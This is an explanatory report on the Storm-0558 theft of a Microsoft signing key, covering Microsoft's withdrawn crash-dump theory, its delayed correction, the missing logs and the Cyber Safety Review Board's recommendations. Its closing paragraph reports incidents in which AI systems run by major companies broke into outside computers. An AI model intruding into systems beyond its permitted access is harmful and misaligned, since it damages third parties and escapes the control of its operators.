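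An insider who copied the key at its creation would also have had a single old copy. Microsoft investigated this possibility, found no evidence of insider involvement, and told the Board it considered it unlikely. It also reported no sign of an intrusion into its identity system and no breach of the signing environment's perimeter. The crash-dump theory is appealing partly because engineers would have moved the dump out themselves, leaving no breach to find. But the significance of finding no evidence of an event in 2016 or 2021 depends on which records from those years Microsoft still had.

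### Is it still the leading theory?

Microsoft and the Board describe Microsoft's confidence in the theory differently. In the March 2024 note, Microsoft wrote that its "leading hypothesis remains" that operational errors let key material out of the signing environment, and that Storm-0558 then reached it in a debugging environment through a compromised engineering account. In a report dated eight days later, the Board wrote that after Microsoft realised it had no evidence of the key in a dump, Microsoft considered the crash-dump theory "no longer any more probable than other theories".

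Both statements can be true, because Microsoft's hypothesis no longer mentions a crash dump. "Operational errors" could cover an engineer copying a key into a test file, or a memory snapshot taken deliberately to study a fault. Such mistakes together could be more likely than any rival explanation, even if the April 2021 crash-dump story alone is not. Microsoft may also have changed its ranking of the explanations between late 2023 and March 2024.

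The Board read the note less generously, remarking that Microsoft "did not recant its initial crash dump theory as a likely root cause". This criticism has some merit, since Microsoft kept the debugging environment and the engineer's account in its explanation, and debugging environments exist largely to hold dumps. A reader of the note could easily conclude that the September explanation was right apart from some details.

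Microsoft's failure to find the dump does not rule out the crash-dump theory. After re-examining the 2021 intrusion, Microsoft began scanning its network for the 2016 key, and it told the Board that this work was continuing. Even a search for the key's exact bytes would miss a dump deleted before 2023, and Microsoft did not say how long it kept dumps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator gives the crash-dump theory a 50% chance before the search. If a dump that once existed had a 20% chance of surviving and being found, a failed search lowers the theory's probability to about 44%. If that chance was 90%, the probability falls to about 9%. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell which case is closer to the truth without knowing how long dumps survived and how much of the network the company has searched.

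Other facts also support Microsoft's hypothesis. The group was in the corporate network in 2021 and was interested in login systems, and by Microsoft's account the rules then in force would have let a dump out. These facts show opportunity, but the Board found that Microsoft had not identified a dump containing the key "or any other evidence of the key having been moved inappropriately". Operational error can fairly be called the best available guess, but many accounts of the breach after September 2023 called the crash dump the cause, which no one has established.

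### Why the correction took six months

Soon after publishing the September post, Microsoft realised that its account of the dump was wrong. It told the Board so in a November 2023 interview, adding that it was considering an update but had not decided when to publish one.

The Board asked again in writing. Microsoft replied that it could not describe its deliberations about updating its statements without disclosing "attorney-client privileged information", meaning confidential communications with its lawyers. It said it would keep assessing whether to update the post once the investigation was complete. The investigation had no end date, so this did not commit Microsoft to a correction. On 5 March 2024 the company told the Board that it would publish an update in the near future, and it did so a week later. The wrong account had stood for 188 days, including about four months after Microsoft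 admitted the error to the Board. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the Board had pressed the company over several meetings to tell the public that the theory was unproven.

Early in the review, Microsoft had told the Board that the errors in the post were "not material". The argument for this view is that the correction gave customers nothing to act on. Microsoft had disabled the key and fixed the mail flaw, and the number of victims was the same whether or not the key had been in a dump. Smith defended the delay in similar terms when Representative Clay Higgins asked him about it at the June 2024 hearing. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Smith said his staff had told him that the changed hypothesis gave nobody "useful or actionable information". Higgins did not accept the answer, and Smith replied that he had raised the same objection inside the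 company.

The Board rejected the argument because customers had relied on the post. It wrote that losing a signing key is serious, but losing one by unknown means is much worse, because the company cannot know whether it has fixed the weakness that exposed it. Customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause could not properly judge the risk of keeping their data in its cloud.

The Board has the better case. Microsoft told customers three times in the September post that it had corrected the faults that exposed the key, evidently because it thought they would want to know. If that was worth publishing, so was the fact that the company did not know whether those faults had caused the loss. The correction also gave other providers a reason to check everywhere their keys had been, when the September post might have led them to check only their crash dumps.

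Smith was less defensive with Representative Eric Swalwell, who asked at the same hearing what the company had learned from its handling of the post. Smith said Microsoft had updated it four times, which was "at least one time too few". The post shows only one dated update, so he may have been counting the company's other posts about the breach. His answer was about communication and gave no cause for the theft.

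In his written testimony for the hearing, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised, including the late correction. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said in his opening statement that it was still not known how the intruders had obtained the key.

In the March 2024 note, Microsoft promised further updates if they were relevant to its customers or the industry. That note was still the latest update on the page in June 2026. The September account, which Microsoft had withdrawn, remained beneath it, including a list of completed repairs in which Microsoft says it resolved the "race condition that allowed the signing key to be present in crash dumps".

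## Which logs existed, and which were missing?

Microsoft said it had no record of the theft of the 2016 key because of its log retention policies, which set how long it keeps logs before deleting them. A longer retention period would not have preserved the other missing records of the breach. Some events were never logged. Microsoft logged others only for customers with an expensive licence, or held the records but gave the victim only part of them.

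| Why the record was missing | Example | Who lacked it | Would longer retention have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retention rule deleted it | Activity on Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 that might have shown the theft | Microsoft | Yes, if the log covered the right event |
| No log covered the event | The presence of a key in a crash dump, if such a dump existed | Everyone | No |
| Microsoft recorded it only under a premium licence | Access to emails at the Commerce Department before late June 2023 | The customer | No |
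| Microsoft held it but shared only part | Microsoft's internal logs of the intruder's activity | The customer | No |

The breach came to light because one victim had paid for the premium record and had staff who used it.

### How the State Department caught the intrusion

The State Department had bought Microsoft's G5 licence, which is designed for government agencies and includes extra logging, including a log called MailItemsAccessed. According to *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, Microsoft's mail service adds an entry to this log when a licensed user's mail is opened, through any program and any type of connection. Each entry includes an AppID, which identifies the application that opened the mail.

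The AppID was important because a forged token looked right in most other ways. It named a real employee, and the mail server accepted it. Suppose Ana, the hypothetical agency employee, always reads her mail in Outlook on her desktop. A log entry in her name at 10 a.m. is unremarkable, but if its AppID belongs to an application that doesn't normally open mail at her agency, her security team has a reason to look closer.

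According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the State Department's security team had spent three years dealing with odd access to mailboxes. The team used MailItemsAccessed to list every application that touched the department's mailboxes, compared each application's activity with its normal pattern, and wrote rules to flag anything unusual. One of these rules, called "Big Yellow Taxi" internally, set off the alerts of 16 June 2023.

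The alerts could have come from normal activity, and the rule had raised false alarms before. State rated the event as moderate but investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday. By Monday, the end of a holiday weekend, it had confirmed that an intruder had entered six accounts. State later told the FBI that the intruder had been in its mailboxes between 13 and 20 June. If so, the department noticed the first anomaly about two days after the intruder arrived.

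CISA and FBI knew of no audit log other than MailItemsAccessed that would have detected the activity. CISA also tested how dependable that log was. Without the stolen key, CISA couldn't forge a token, so it generated its own tokens in Outlook Web Access and used them to download mail through the interface that Storm-0558 had used. Investigators later examined the group's tools and confirmed that the test matched the group's method in everything except the forgery. CISA concluded that the group could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed entries.

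But an organisation also had to read the log. TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board slams Microsoft security failures* (2024) attributes the detection to the premium licence alone, which leaves out this step. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. It also found that few victims, if any, had bought the same licence as State. The breach therefore cannot show how many victims would have noticed the intruder if they had had the log.

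Even State did not find every compromised account in its logs. It found 12 by 24 June and one more later, from a disk copy of a rented server the intruder had used. The US government had obtained the copy from the hosting company through a legal order. The logs available to customers also did not show how the intruder's tokens were related, which made the activity harder to follow.

### What the other victims could not see

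Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June, a week after State's report, that the department was a victim. Microsoft first dated the theft of data to 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed that the group had been in Commerce's systems since 6 June.

Commerce did not have the G5 licence. Microsoft switched on the extra logging after the discovery, but it could not supply earlier MailItemsAccessed entries because it had never collected them for Commerce. SecurityWeek, a security news site, reported that customers without the top licence complained of having "zero visibility" to investigate.

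Microsoft told Commerce that some of its information about the intrusion came from extra logging that its internal teams use to track intruders. Commerce asked for those logs so that it could assess the intrusion itself, including whether the group had reached its bureaus. Microsoft supplied parts of the department's general audit log and a list of internet addresses to search for. The Board found that this incomplete data hindered Commerce's assessment. Commerce collected the affected users' devices and temporarily suspended their mailboxes, though the group had not needed access to any device.

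British investigators had the same difficulty because none of the UK victims had the enhanced logging. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Microsoft at first reported three affected accounts, then found more victims. The NCSC also had to choose between shutting down the compromised systems and leaving them running to study the intrusion and check that the group could not return. By its second week, it had moved on to working out what the group had taken. The Board gives no figure for the stolen British emails, whereas State could report losing about 60,000.

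The Board writes that Microsoft "could not, or in some cases did not," give victims a full view of the data. Microsoft could not supply entries it had never collected, and the remedy is to record them for every customer. In July 2023 it promised wider access to logs, and it has since extended premium logging to more customers. The cases where Microsoft held records but did not fully share them need a different remedy and are harder to judge.

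Laws and contracts limited what Microsoft could tell the government about victims without their consent. Microsoft could not at first tell agencies which of their employees had had personal email stolen, and it suggested that the government obtain a warrant. The FBI received a list of affected accounts on 10 July. This restriction is reasonable, because a person's private mailbox is not the employer's business, but it does not explain why Commerce received only part of the data about its own mailboxes. Perhaps the internal logs mixed many customers' data or would have revealed how Microsoft tracks intruders, but the Board does not report that Microsoft gave either reason.

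Microsoft was also slow to contact CISA, because it did not yet know the cause and wanted more certainty before sharing data. It had some reason to hold back untested theories, since its early theory about stolen tokens had led the NCSC to lose two days collecting devices. But that reason did not apply to logs, which would have let CISA and the victims test the theories themselves.

### What use of the key revealed

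Microsoft's logs were much better evidence of how Storm-0558 used the key than of how the group got it. The first useful clue was that some logins matched no token in the identity system's logs, whereas a genuine login should have matched one.

Forged enterprise tokens were easy to identify. Microsoft never signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so any enterprise token signed with the 2016 consumer key was a forgery.

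Tokens for personal accounts normally carry a consumer signature, so the search worked for those accounts only because Microsoft had stopped signing with the stolen key. Microsoft had not withdrawn the key, however, which made the intrusion possible. Had the group stolen a key in current use, its forged tokens for personal accounts would have carried the same signature as genuine ones, and Microsoft would have had to check each token against its records of the tokens it had issued.

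Storm-0558 kept trying to use the key after Microsoft invalidated it, and the Board reports that these requests helped Microsoft work out how far the group's access had extended. Microsoft also obtained the malware that the group used to sign tokens, which helped it focus the search of its logs. Microsoft believes it knows exactly how many people the group targeted.

Microsoft's investigation began after the State Department called. Microsoft had records of logins and of the tokens it had issued, but nobody had noticed that some logins had no matching issued token. According to the Board, Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion itself with an alert for tokens that its systems would not have produced.

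Investigators also could not tell from the forged tokens how the key was stolen, because the tokens would be the same whether the thief had copied the key from a crash dump, bought it from an insider or found it in a test file.

### Why the start date is uncertain

Microsoft (2023) gave 15 May as the start date in its first post about the breach, but that date may reflect the 30-day limit on its logs rather than when the group arrived.

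State reported the activity on 16 June, so records kept for 30 days would have gone back to 17 May. They would not show any earlier intrusion, even if the group had been reading mail since the winter. The earliest known intrusion was on 15 May, which suggests that some records were kept slightly longer than 30 days or that some of the evidence came from elsewhere.

Microsoft did have other evidence, a list of internet servers that the group used. The list includes eight proxy servers that Microsoft first saw before 15 May, the earliest on 9 March, so its evidence of the group's servers went back well beyond 30 days. The first listed server with a control panel for using tokens dates from 15 May.

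This gives some support to the published date, since Microsoft might have seen any earlier control panel. But Microsoft developed its method of tracking these panels during the investigation, and the group could have run its first forgeries from a different kind of server. The proxies do not settle the question either, because the group also sends phishing emails and so has other uses for proxies. The evidence shows that the intrusion began by mid-May, and it plausibly began then.

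The uncertainty also affects the number of victims. Microsoft counted them by searching its logs for the key's signature. If the group had read a mailbox only in February 2023, and the record of that access had expired, the search would have missed it. Enterprise mail had been vulnerable since 2022, and personal accounts for as long as the group had the key. The published totals are well supported for the weeks that the logs covered, but they are a minimum for the whole period in which the group could have used the key.

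Microsoft did not make this distinction in July 2023, when it told customers that if it had not contacted them, its investigations indicated that the group had not affected them. Microsoft had much less basis for that reassurance for any time before the logs began.

### How long would Microsoft have had to keep its logs?

The 30-day figure comes from the investigation of the email intrusion. Microsoft has not said how long it kept records of its corporate network, where it believes the key was stolen.

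Some evidence from 2021 survived. Microsoft could describe the April–August 2021 compromise to the Board, including which documents the group had opened. The Board writes that Microsoft "reexamined" this intrusion in 2023, so the company may have kept material from an earlier inquiry. The surviving evidence covered the documents but not the theft of a key.

The table shows which log records would have remained under different retention rules on 16 June 2023, when the State Department alerted Microsoft. It assumes that the log recorded the right events and that Microsoft stopped deleting records that day.

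| Retention rule | Oldest record left on 16 June 2023 | How much of the April–August 2021 compromise remains |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 17 May 2023 | None |
| One year | 16 June 2022 | None |
| Two years | 16 June 2021 | About half, from mid-June 2021 |
| Two and a half years | 16 December 2020 | All |
| Life of the key | 2016 | All |

Keeping logs for two years would have lost those from April, May and the first half of June 2021. The crash that Microsoft described in September 2023 happened in April 2021, so its record would have gone, as would the record of a dump being moved to the debugging environment if someone moved one soon afterwards. A record of the theft itself might have survived if the theft happened late in the compromise. Investigators could then have seen an intruder copy a file, but not where the file came from.

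The assumption that deletion stopped on 16 June is also generous, because Microsoft then thought it was dealing with tokens stolen from customers' devices and had no particular reason to protect two-year-old records of its own network. It recognised the stolen key on about 26 June. Under a two-year rule, ten more days of 2021 logs would have been deleted by then.

US government policy already requires some logs to be kept for two and a half years. CISA and FBI cite an Office of Management and Budget rule that federal agencies must keep Microsoft audit logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to search. The rule doesn't apply to Microsoft's internal logs, but the same retention period, applied to the right logs, would have covered the whole 2021 compromise.

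That would be a lucky coincidence, though. If Storm-0558 had stolen the key in 2018, investigators would have needed five years of records. If the group took the key during the 2021 compromise, at least 20 months passed before its first known use, and nobody outside the group knows why. Microsoft describes the group as keenly aware of its targets' logging policies, so it may have waited for the records to expire. Or it may not have known that a consumer key could open enterprise mail until some time after the mail system changed in 2022.

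The Board recommends keeping such logs for as long as a key is in active use and at least two years after it expires. Tying retention to the key's life avoids having to guess how long a thief will wait, but the two years have to start when servers stop accepting the key. The 2016 key's certificate expired on 4 April 2021, but servers accepted the key until the summer of 2023. A company that followed a two-year rule but counted from the certificate date could have deleted every record on 4 April 2023, ten weeks before State's report.

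The obvious objection to keeping logs for many years is cost. Records of requests to a key store are probably cheap to keep that long, because there are few of them compared with records of customers opening emails. Records of everything engineers do in a debugging environment are much bulkier. Microsoft's theory is that the key was stolen from the debugging environment, so keeping only the key store records would not have been enough to test it.

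### Events that no log recorded

If Microsoft had kept every log it made from 2016 onwards, and if the crash-dump theory is right, investigators might have found records of the April 2021 crash, the transfer of a file to the corporate network and, later, the engineer's account opening that file. The logs still would not have shown that the file contained the key, and investigators would have needed the dump itself to establish that.

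Microsoft's explanation that the logs had expired is therefore hard to assess. It suggests that records of the theft once existed, but Microsoft has not said what the debugging environment logged in 2021. If the environment did not log which files people opened or copied, keeping the logs longer would not have filled that gap.

Companies whose own applications accept Microsoft logins had a similar problem. In September 2023, Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* advised them to scan their logs for evidence of the activity. But Wiz had already found that most of those logs could not reveal a forged token, so a company that found nothing learned very little.

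### What can the missing logs prove?

Because logs are missing, nobody can currently establish how or when the key left Microsoft. The missing logs do not make the crash-dump theory more likely. The lack of an entry in the key store's log fits that theory, since a key that left in a crash dump would not have created one. But if Microsoft deleted the log, a thief who requested the key directly from the key store would have left no surviving entry either.

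An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether the log still exists. Suppose an investigator gives the crash-dump theory a 40% chance and gives the other 60% to the theory that a thief requested the key from the key store. If Microsoft still had a complete log of requests, such a thief might have a 10% chance of going unnoticed in a search of it. A search that found nothing suspicious would then raise the chance of the crash-dump theory to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 87%. If Microsoft has deleted the log, a search would find nothing under either theory, so the chance of the crash-dump theory stays at 40%.

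An old log with no trace of the thief can still be valuable, because it can rule out the routes that would have left one. Without such logs, Microsoft has had to weigh its 46 hypotheses mostly on what was technically possible and what it knows of the group's habits.

Because these logs are missing, they also cannot be used to show that the 2016 key was the only one taken. In its first post, Microsoft said it had no indications that the group had used any other signing key, but a thief can hold a key without using it. Three days later, Microsoft went further and wrote that its enterprise keys "were not impacted".

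The logs are weak support for that stronger claim. The 2016 key was easy to spot because it was the wrong key for enterprise mail and nobody else was using it. A stolen enterprise key would have produced tokens with the right signature and issuer. To find them, Microsoft would have had to compare logins across its whole mail service with its records of issued tokens, and it has not said whether it did. Even a complete comparison could have covered only the weeks for which records survived.

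## What did the Cyber Safety Review Board conclude and recommend?

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and should never have happened. It found Microsoft's security culture inadequate and made 25 recommendations, most of them to cloud providers in general or to US agencies. One that deals directly with the missing evidence is that providers should keep records of access to a signing key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years afterward. The Board had no power to enforce the recommendations, and it lost all its members in January 2025.

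### How the Board worked

President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following February to review significant cyber incidents and recommend improvements. Greene (2025) writes in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* that its designers modelled it loosely on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Greene led the White House team that drafted Biden's order and later sat on the Board.

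Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas assigned the Microsoft case to the Board on 11 August 2023. The Board had already reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and the hacking group Lapsus$. Mayorkas also asked it to look at how cloud providers in general handle logins, so it questioned Microsoft's competitors as well.

Twelve members took part in the review. Eight were federal officials, from the Departments of Homeland Security, Justice and Defense, two White House offices, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA. The other four served in a personal capacity and came from a think tank, a bank, the telecoms company Verizon and the non-profit Center for Internet Security.

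The Board could not compel anyone to talk to it, so the 20 organisations it consulted took part voluntarily, in meetings and in writing. They included the State and Commerce Departments, the British and Canadian cybersecurity agencies, Congressman Don Bacon's office, and several of Microsoft's competitors, including Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Oracle and the security firm CrowdStrike.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. About a quarter of the report's 179 footnotes are just the word "Anonymized", and many others cite a private meeting with Microsoft. Microsoft's word is good evidence for damaging facts, such as that it stopped rotating keys in 2021, because the company had no reason to invent them. It is weaker evidence for reassuring claims, such as that there was no sign an intruder had entered its identity system.

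### Microsoft's cooperation

The Board's chair and deputy chair thanked Microsoft for its "full cooperation" and believed it had answered all their questions to the best of its ability. The company began supplying briefings and documents in November 2023.

When the Board asked about correcting the September post, Microsoft claimed attorney-client privilege. Subpoena power would probably not have changed that answer, since a subpoena does not normally override the privilege. It might have helped elsewhere, because the Board could have demanded Microsoft's records of its search for the crash dump, or its retention rules from 2021, instead of depending on what the company chose to supply.

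### The seven grounds

The Board gave seven reasons for its judgement of Microsoft's culture:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that let the intrusion succeed.
2. It did not detect the theft of its key and learned of the intrusion from a customer.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. It let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network.
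5. It left its inaccurate account of the theft uncorrected for months.
6. In January 2024 it disclosed another intrusion, by a Russian state group it calls Midnight Blizzard, which reached senior staff's email and later some source code.
7. Its products are so widely used that it has to meet the highest standards.

The Board's case depends on its first five reasons, because the sixth concerns an incident outside its remit that it did not investigate, and the seventh sets the standard for judging Microsoft and is not evidence of a failure. The Board conceded that any one of the failings might be understandable by itself.

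The best evidence that the problem was Microsoft's culture, and not just individual mistakes, is that the company stopped rotating consumer keys after an outage without finishing an automated replacement. It chose availability over security and left that choice in place for two years. The Board went further and wrote that Microsoft had "deprioritized" security investment, but its report gives no figures for Microsoft's security spending and does not compare it with other companies' budgets.

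### What would have prevented the breach?

The Board supported the word "preventable" with several counterfactuals, the first about the key's age. It wrote that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating consumer keys by hand, finished automating the process or set up alerts for old keys. This is convincing for rotation, as long as rotation includes withdrawing the old key, but less convincing for alerts. Microsoft had planned to retire this key in March 2021 and postponed the work, so its staff had known about the key's age at least once without removing it.

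The second flaw was that the mail system accepted consumer keys for enterprise accounts. If it had rejected them, the intruders could not have entered the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other enterprise customer, but the 503 personal accounts would still have been open to them. Fixing only this flaw might also have delayed the discovery, because the alarm came from a rule that monitored the State Department's mailboxes. Intruders who read only personal mail would never have triggered it.

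The third is the alert for forged tokens that Microsoft lacked.

All three concern what Storm-0558 did with the key, and none explains how the key was stolen. The Board did not know how that happened, so it could not say what would have prevented it. Its finding that the intrusion was preventable is well supported for the reading of the mailboxes, but it does not extend to the theft of the key.

### Google, Amazon and Oracle

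The Board found that other providers had rebuilt their login systems after Operation Aurora.

Google moved as far as it could to stateful tokens, recording a unique identifier in a database for each credential it issues. When somebody presents a credential, Google can check that it issued it. A forged token would fail this check even with a valid signature, because it has no entry in the database. Google also automated key rotation where possible and shortened the life of the tokens it does not record.

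AWS gives each customer separate keys for each user or role, and derives narrower keys from them for signing. Each signature authorises one specific action, so someone who intercepts a signed request to list files can't turn it into a request to delete them. Oracle requires each customer to sign every request with its own key pair.

In Microsoft's consumer system, by contrast, a single key could sign a token for any user. Google is the closest comparison because it also runs email for the general public. AWS and Oracle mainly serve organisations whose software sends requests to their servers, and giving each of those customers a key is easier than giving one to every person with a free mailbox.

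The Board took these descriptions from meetings with the three companies, all Microsoft rivals, and did not report testing the controls. But the descriptions are specific, and the Board wrote only that each practice it recommended was used by at least one major provider.

### Recommendation 6: keys and tokens

In Recommendation 6, the Board asks providers to design their login systems so that a single theft cannot compromise everything. It lists eight practices and says each would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion, but they help in very different ways. The last column of the table covers the case of a thief who already has a signing key.

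| Practice | What the provider does | Effect on a thief with a signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Stateful tokens | Records each token it issues and checks the record when someone uses it | Servers refuse forged tokens |
| Frequent automatic rotation | Replaces keys often, for example monthly | The key soon stops working, unless the thief can also steal the next one |
| Separate keys for each customer | Limits each key to one customer | The thief reaches one customer |
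| Bound tokens | Ties each token to a particular request or session | Probably little, because the thief can tie a forged token to a session of their own |
| Common libraries | Checks tokens with the same code in every service | Removes gaps such as the missing issuer check, though an error in the shared code would affect every service |
| Secure key storage | Keeps keys in isolated systems, such as hardware security modules | None, since it acts before the theft |
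| Linkable tokens | Shows in customers' logs which tokens came from the same login | Investigators can trace the thief more easily |
| Proprietary data in tokens | Puts a private marker in genuine tokens | Raises an alarm, unless the thief has copied the marker |

Stateful tokens would have been the most effective defense against Storm-0558, but the Board noted that outside companies that accept a provider's logins can't use them. The "login with Microsoft" sites that worried Wiz would therefore have stayed exposed.

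In 2021 the group got into Microsoft's corporate network by reusing an engineer's token, which would have been much harder if the token had been bound to one session. With bound tokens, British investigators would also not have had to search for stolen tokens.

Secure storage is the only practice on the list that would have made the key harder to take. The Board accepted that traditional hardware security modules may not be workable at some scales, and in those cases it asked for isolated storage that releases keys as rarely as possible.

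### Recommendation 5: records of access to keys

Recommendation 5 responds directly to Microsoft's failure to determine how and when it lost the key. It asks every cloud provider to review its logging and forensic capabilities for its identity systems, and for any other system whose compromise would expose a whole environment, such as one that holds root keys (the keys on which other keys depend). It has four parts:

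- The provider should keep enough evidence to detect somebody taking this data out. That includes logging all access to these systems and to any private keys stored in them.
- The provider should analyse the logs continuously, looking for unauthorised activity by insiders as well as outsiders.
- It should keep the logs for the whole time the key is in active use and for at least two years after the key expires.
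- For some valuable types of log, it may be appropriate to keep them for at least ten years.

In the text leading up to it, the Board adds that providers should collect forensic evidence in both their production and corporate environments, so that they can establish the true cause of an intrusion. This matters as much as the retention period in Microsoft's case, because the company's leading hypothesis is that the theft happened on its corporate network.

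Under the rule, Microsoft would have had to keep records for the 2016 key for more than nine years, from 2016 until the summer of 2025, if it counted from the day its servers stopped accepting the key. A provider that replaced its keys every month, as Recommendation 6 suggests, would need to keep each key's records for only about 25 months.

Under this wording, a provider could still log every request to its key store and believe it had logged "all access" to its private keys, while missing any copy in a crash dump. The broader aim of detecting the data leaving does cover that case, but the Board left each provider to work out which routes out of its systems leave no record. The Board also did not say which logs providers should keep for ten years. Records of who created, exported or moved a key would be sensible candidates.

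Continuous analysis is the part providers are most likely to neglect, because it takes staff and never ends. The State Department relied on such analysis to discover the intrusion.

### Recommendation 7: annual validation

The Board did not want to rely on providers' own assurances, so Recommendation 7 asks CISA to check each year with the major providers that serve the US government which of the recommended practices they are using. CISA should then publish the results and name any company that refused to answer. The Board could not make CISA do this either, and CISA could not fine companies, but publicity would have given them a reason to cooperate.

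It is unclear whether CISA ever carried out the recommendation. Greene, the agency's senior cybersecurity official until January 2025, mentions changes at Microsoft in his account of what the review achieved, but no annual validation. He also proposes that a revived Board's support staff track between reviews whether anyone had implemented its recommendations, as transport investigators do. That suggests nobody was tracking them systematically, though it doesn't prove that CISA did nothing.

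CISA has since had fewer people for such work. In November 2026 it had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to congressional hearing figures cited in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The White House said that month that CISA had added more than 200 essential staff and expected to hire over 400 more.

### Logs for customers

Three recommendations deal with the logs that most victims lacked. Under Recommendation 4, providers should stop selling detailed security logs as a paid extra. Microsoft had already promised to do so in July 2023, as heise online's *Microsoft responds to online Exchange fiasco* reported, and the Board acknowledged this by writing that Microsoft had charged for the logs "until recently". The Board also accepted that many customers would still need to buy tools to analyse them.

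In Recommendation 10, the board asks providers to agree on a minimum logging standard through a task force led by CISA. Every access to a customer's business data, including by the provider itself, should produce a log that the customer can read at no extra charge and that the provider keeps for at least six months by default. Six months of logs, instead of the usual 30 days, would have gone back to about December 2022, and investigators could have tested whether the intrusion began in mid-May.

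Recommendation 24 asks FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, to require similar logs, also free of charge. This is the strongest of the three because a provider that wants government business has to meet FedRAMP's conditions but can ignore a task force. However, it would protect government customers first, and many of the 2023 victims were private individuals or foreign organisations.

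### Saying what is unknown

In Recommendation 15, the Board asks providers to tell customers and US agencies both what they know and what they do not know when they begin investigating an incident. In Recommendation 16, it asks them to correct significant factual errors promptly once they discover them.

Recommendation 15 addresses a problem seen in this incident. Microsoft was slow to contact CISA because it was unsure of the cause. A company that labels its guesses as guesses can share them sooner, with less risk of misleading anyone. Under the same rule, Microsoft would have said in its September post that it had no crash dump containing the key.

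Recommendation 16 is easier to evade because the Board did not define "promptly" and limited the duty to "significant" errors. A company that judged its errors immaterial, as Microsoft did, could claim to comply without correcting them. Someone other than the company that made the errors probably has to decide which ones are significant.

### Microsoft's response

Microsoft did not dispute the findings in public, and Smith, its president, accepted responsibility for them in Congress. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, sent all staff a directive to "Do Security" whenever security conflicted with another priority. Greene credits the Board with this and calls it "no small feat" for a body less than three years old.

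Greene helped create the Board, so he has an interest in its success, but the timing gives his view some support. The Board had recommended that Microsoft's chief executive take direct charge of its security culture, and Nadella's directive followed the report. Microsoft had begun other changes earlier, announcing its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023, five months before the report. Rob Joyce, a Board member who had represented the National Security Agency, wrote within days of the report's publication that he had already seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its basic security (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

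A directive is weak evidence of lasting change. The Board's report quotes a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told all Microsoft staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features, and the Board concluded that the company had since drifted away from this principle. Nadella gave much the same instruction 22 years later. Better evidence would be the engineering changes themselves and records of features that Microsoft postponed to make them.

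### Criticism of the Board

Some security specialists thought the Board had been fair to Microsoft. *CSRB Report on Microsoft*, a review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, called the report "a well-earned rebuke" and judged that the Board had given the company the benefit of the doubt. Critics have mostly objected to how the Board was set up.

One objection to the review concerns possible conflicts of interest among the Board's members. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* lists Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, as deputy chair. She is not listed among the participants in the Microsoft review, and Dmitri Alperovitch served as deputy chair instead. Alperovitch co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software and was one of the 20 organisations the Board consulted. The report gives only his current post, at a think tank.

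The most damaging facts came from Microsoft rather than from competitors' accusations, so any bias is more likely to have affected the report's tone or its favourable picture of other providers than its account of the breach.

The federal members had interests too. Their government was a victim of the intrusion, a major customer of Microsoft and the author of the security rules that cloud providers had to meet. The Board found that those rules "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance", which is a serious failing. But it mainly recommended updates to the rules and made no finding about any agency's culture.

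Greene's own criticisms are more practical. Members from the technology industry often had to withdraw from reviews because they had ties to so many companies, and the Board could not easily add voting members to replace them. Its founding order said little about which incidents deserved a review. Greene thinks the Microsoft case clearly deserved one, because the Board could question people whom private researchers could not, but he thinks Lapsus$ did not. He would also give the Board a limited power to compel evidence, under outside control, and expects that companies would rarely force the Board to use it.

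Greene considers the Board's closeness to CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. The Board sent its recommendations through CISA's director, and many people saw it as part of the agency. In late 2024, companies hit by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telecoms networks, worried that whatever they told CISA during the emergency would reach the Board. He says he spent a lot of time assuring them that it would not.

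### What became of the Board

The Board never finished its review of Salt Typhoon. In January 2025, at the start of President Donald Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees at once, including the Board's. In a memo, he said the aim was "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*.

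A senior official told senators in February 2025 that the department would reinstate the Board "at the right time", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board*. In March, Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who chaired the House cybersecurity subcommittee, also raised doubts about the Board, writing that he feared its structure prevented it from doing its job. Four Democratic senators called for its immediate return in May. Greene reported that by September 2025 the administration had appointed no new members but had kept the order that created the Board.

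The Board appears not to have returned by late November 2026, since members of Congress were by then proposing new bodies to do similar work. In September, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create an independent five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, that could subpoena witnesses (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Markey was responding to a series of incidents in which AI systems run by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside computers. He argued that the companies largely controlled the investigations and what the public learned from them. Microsoft was in a similar position when it published its account of the crash dump.

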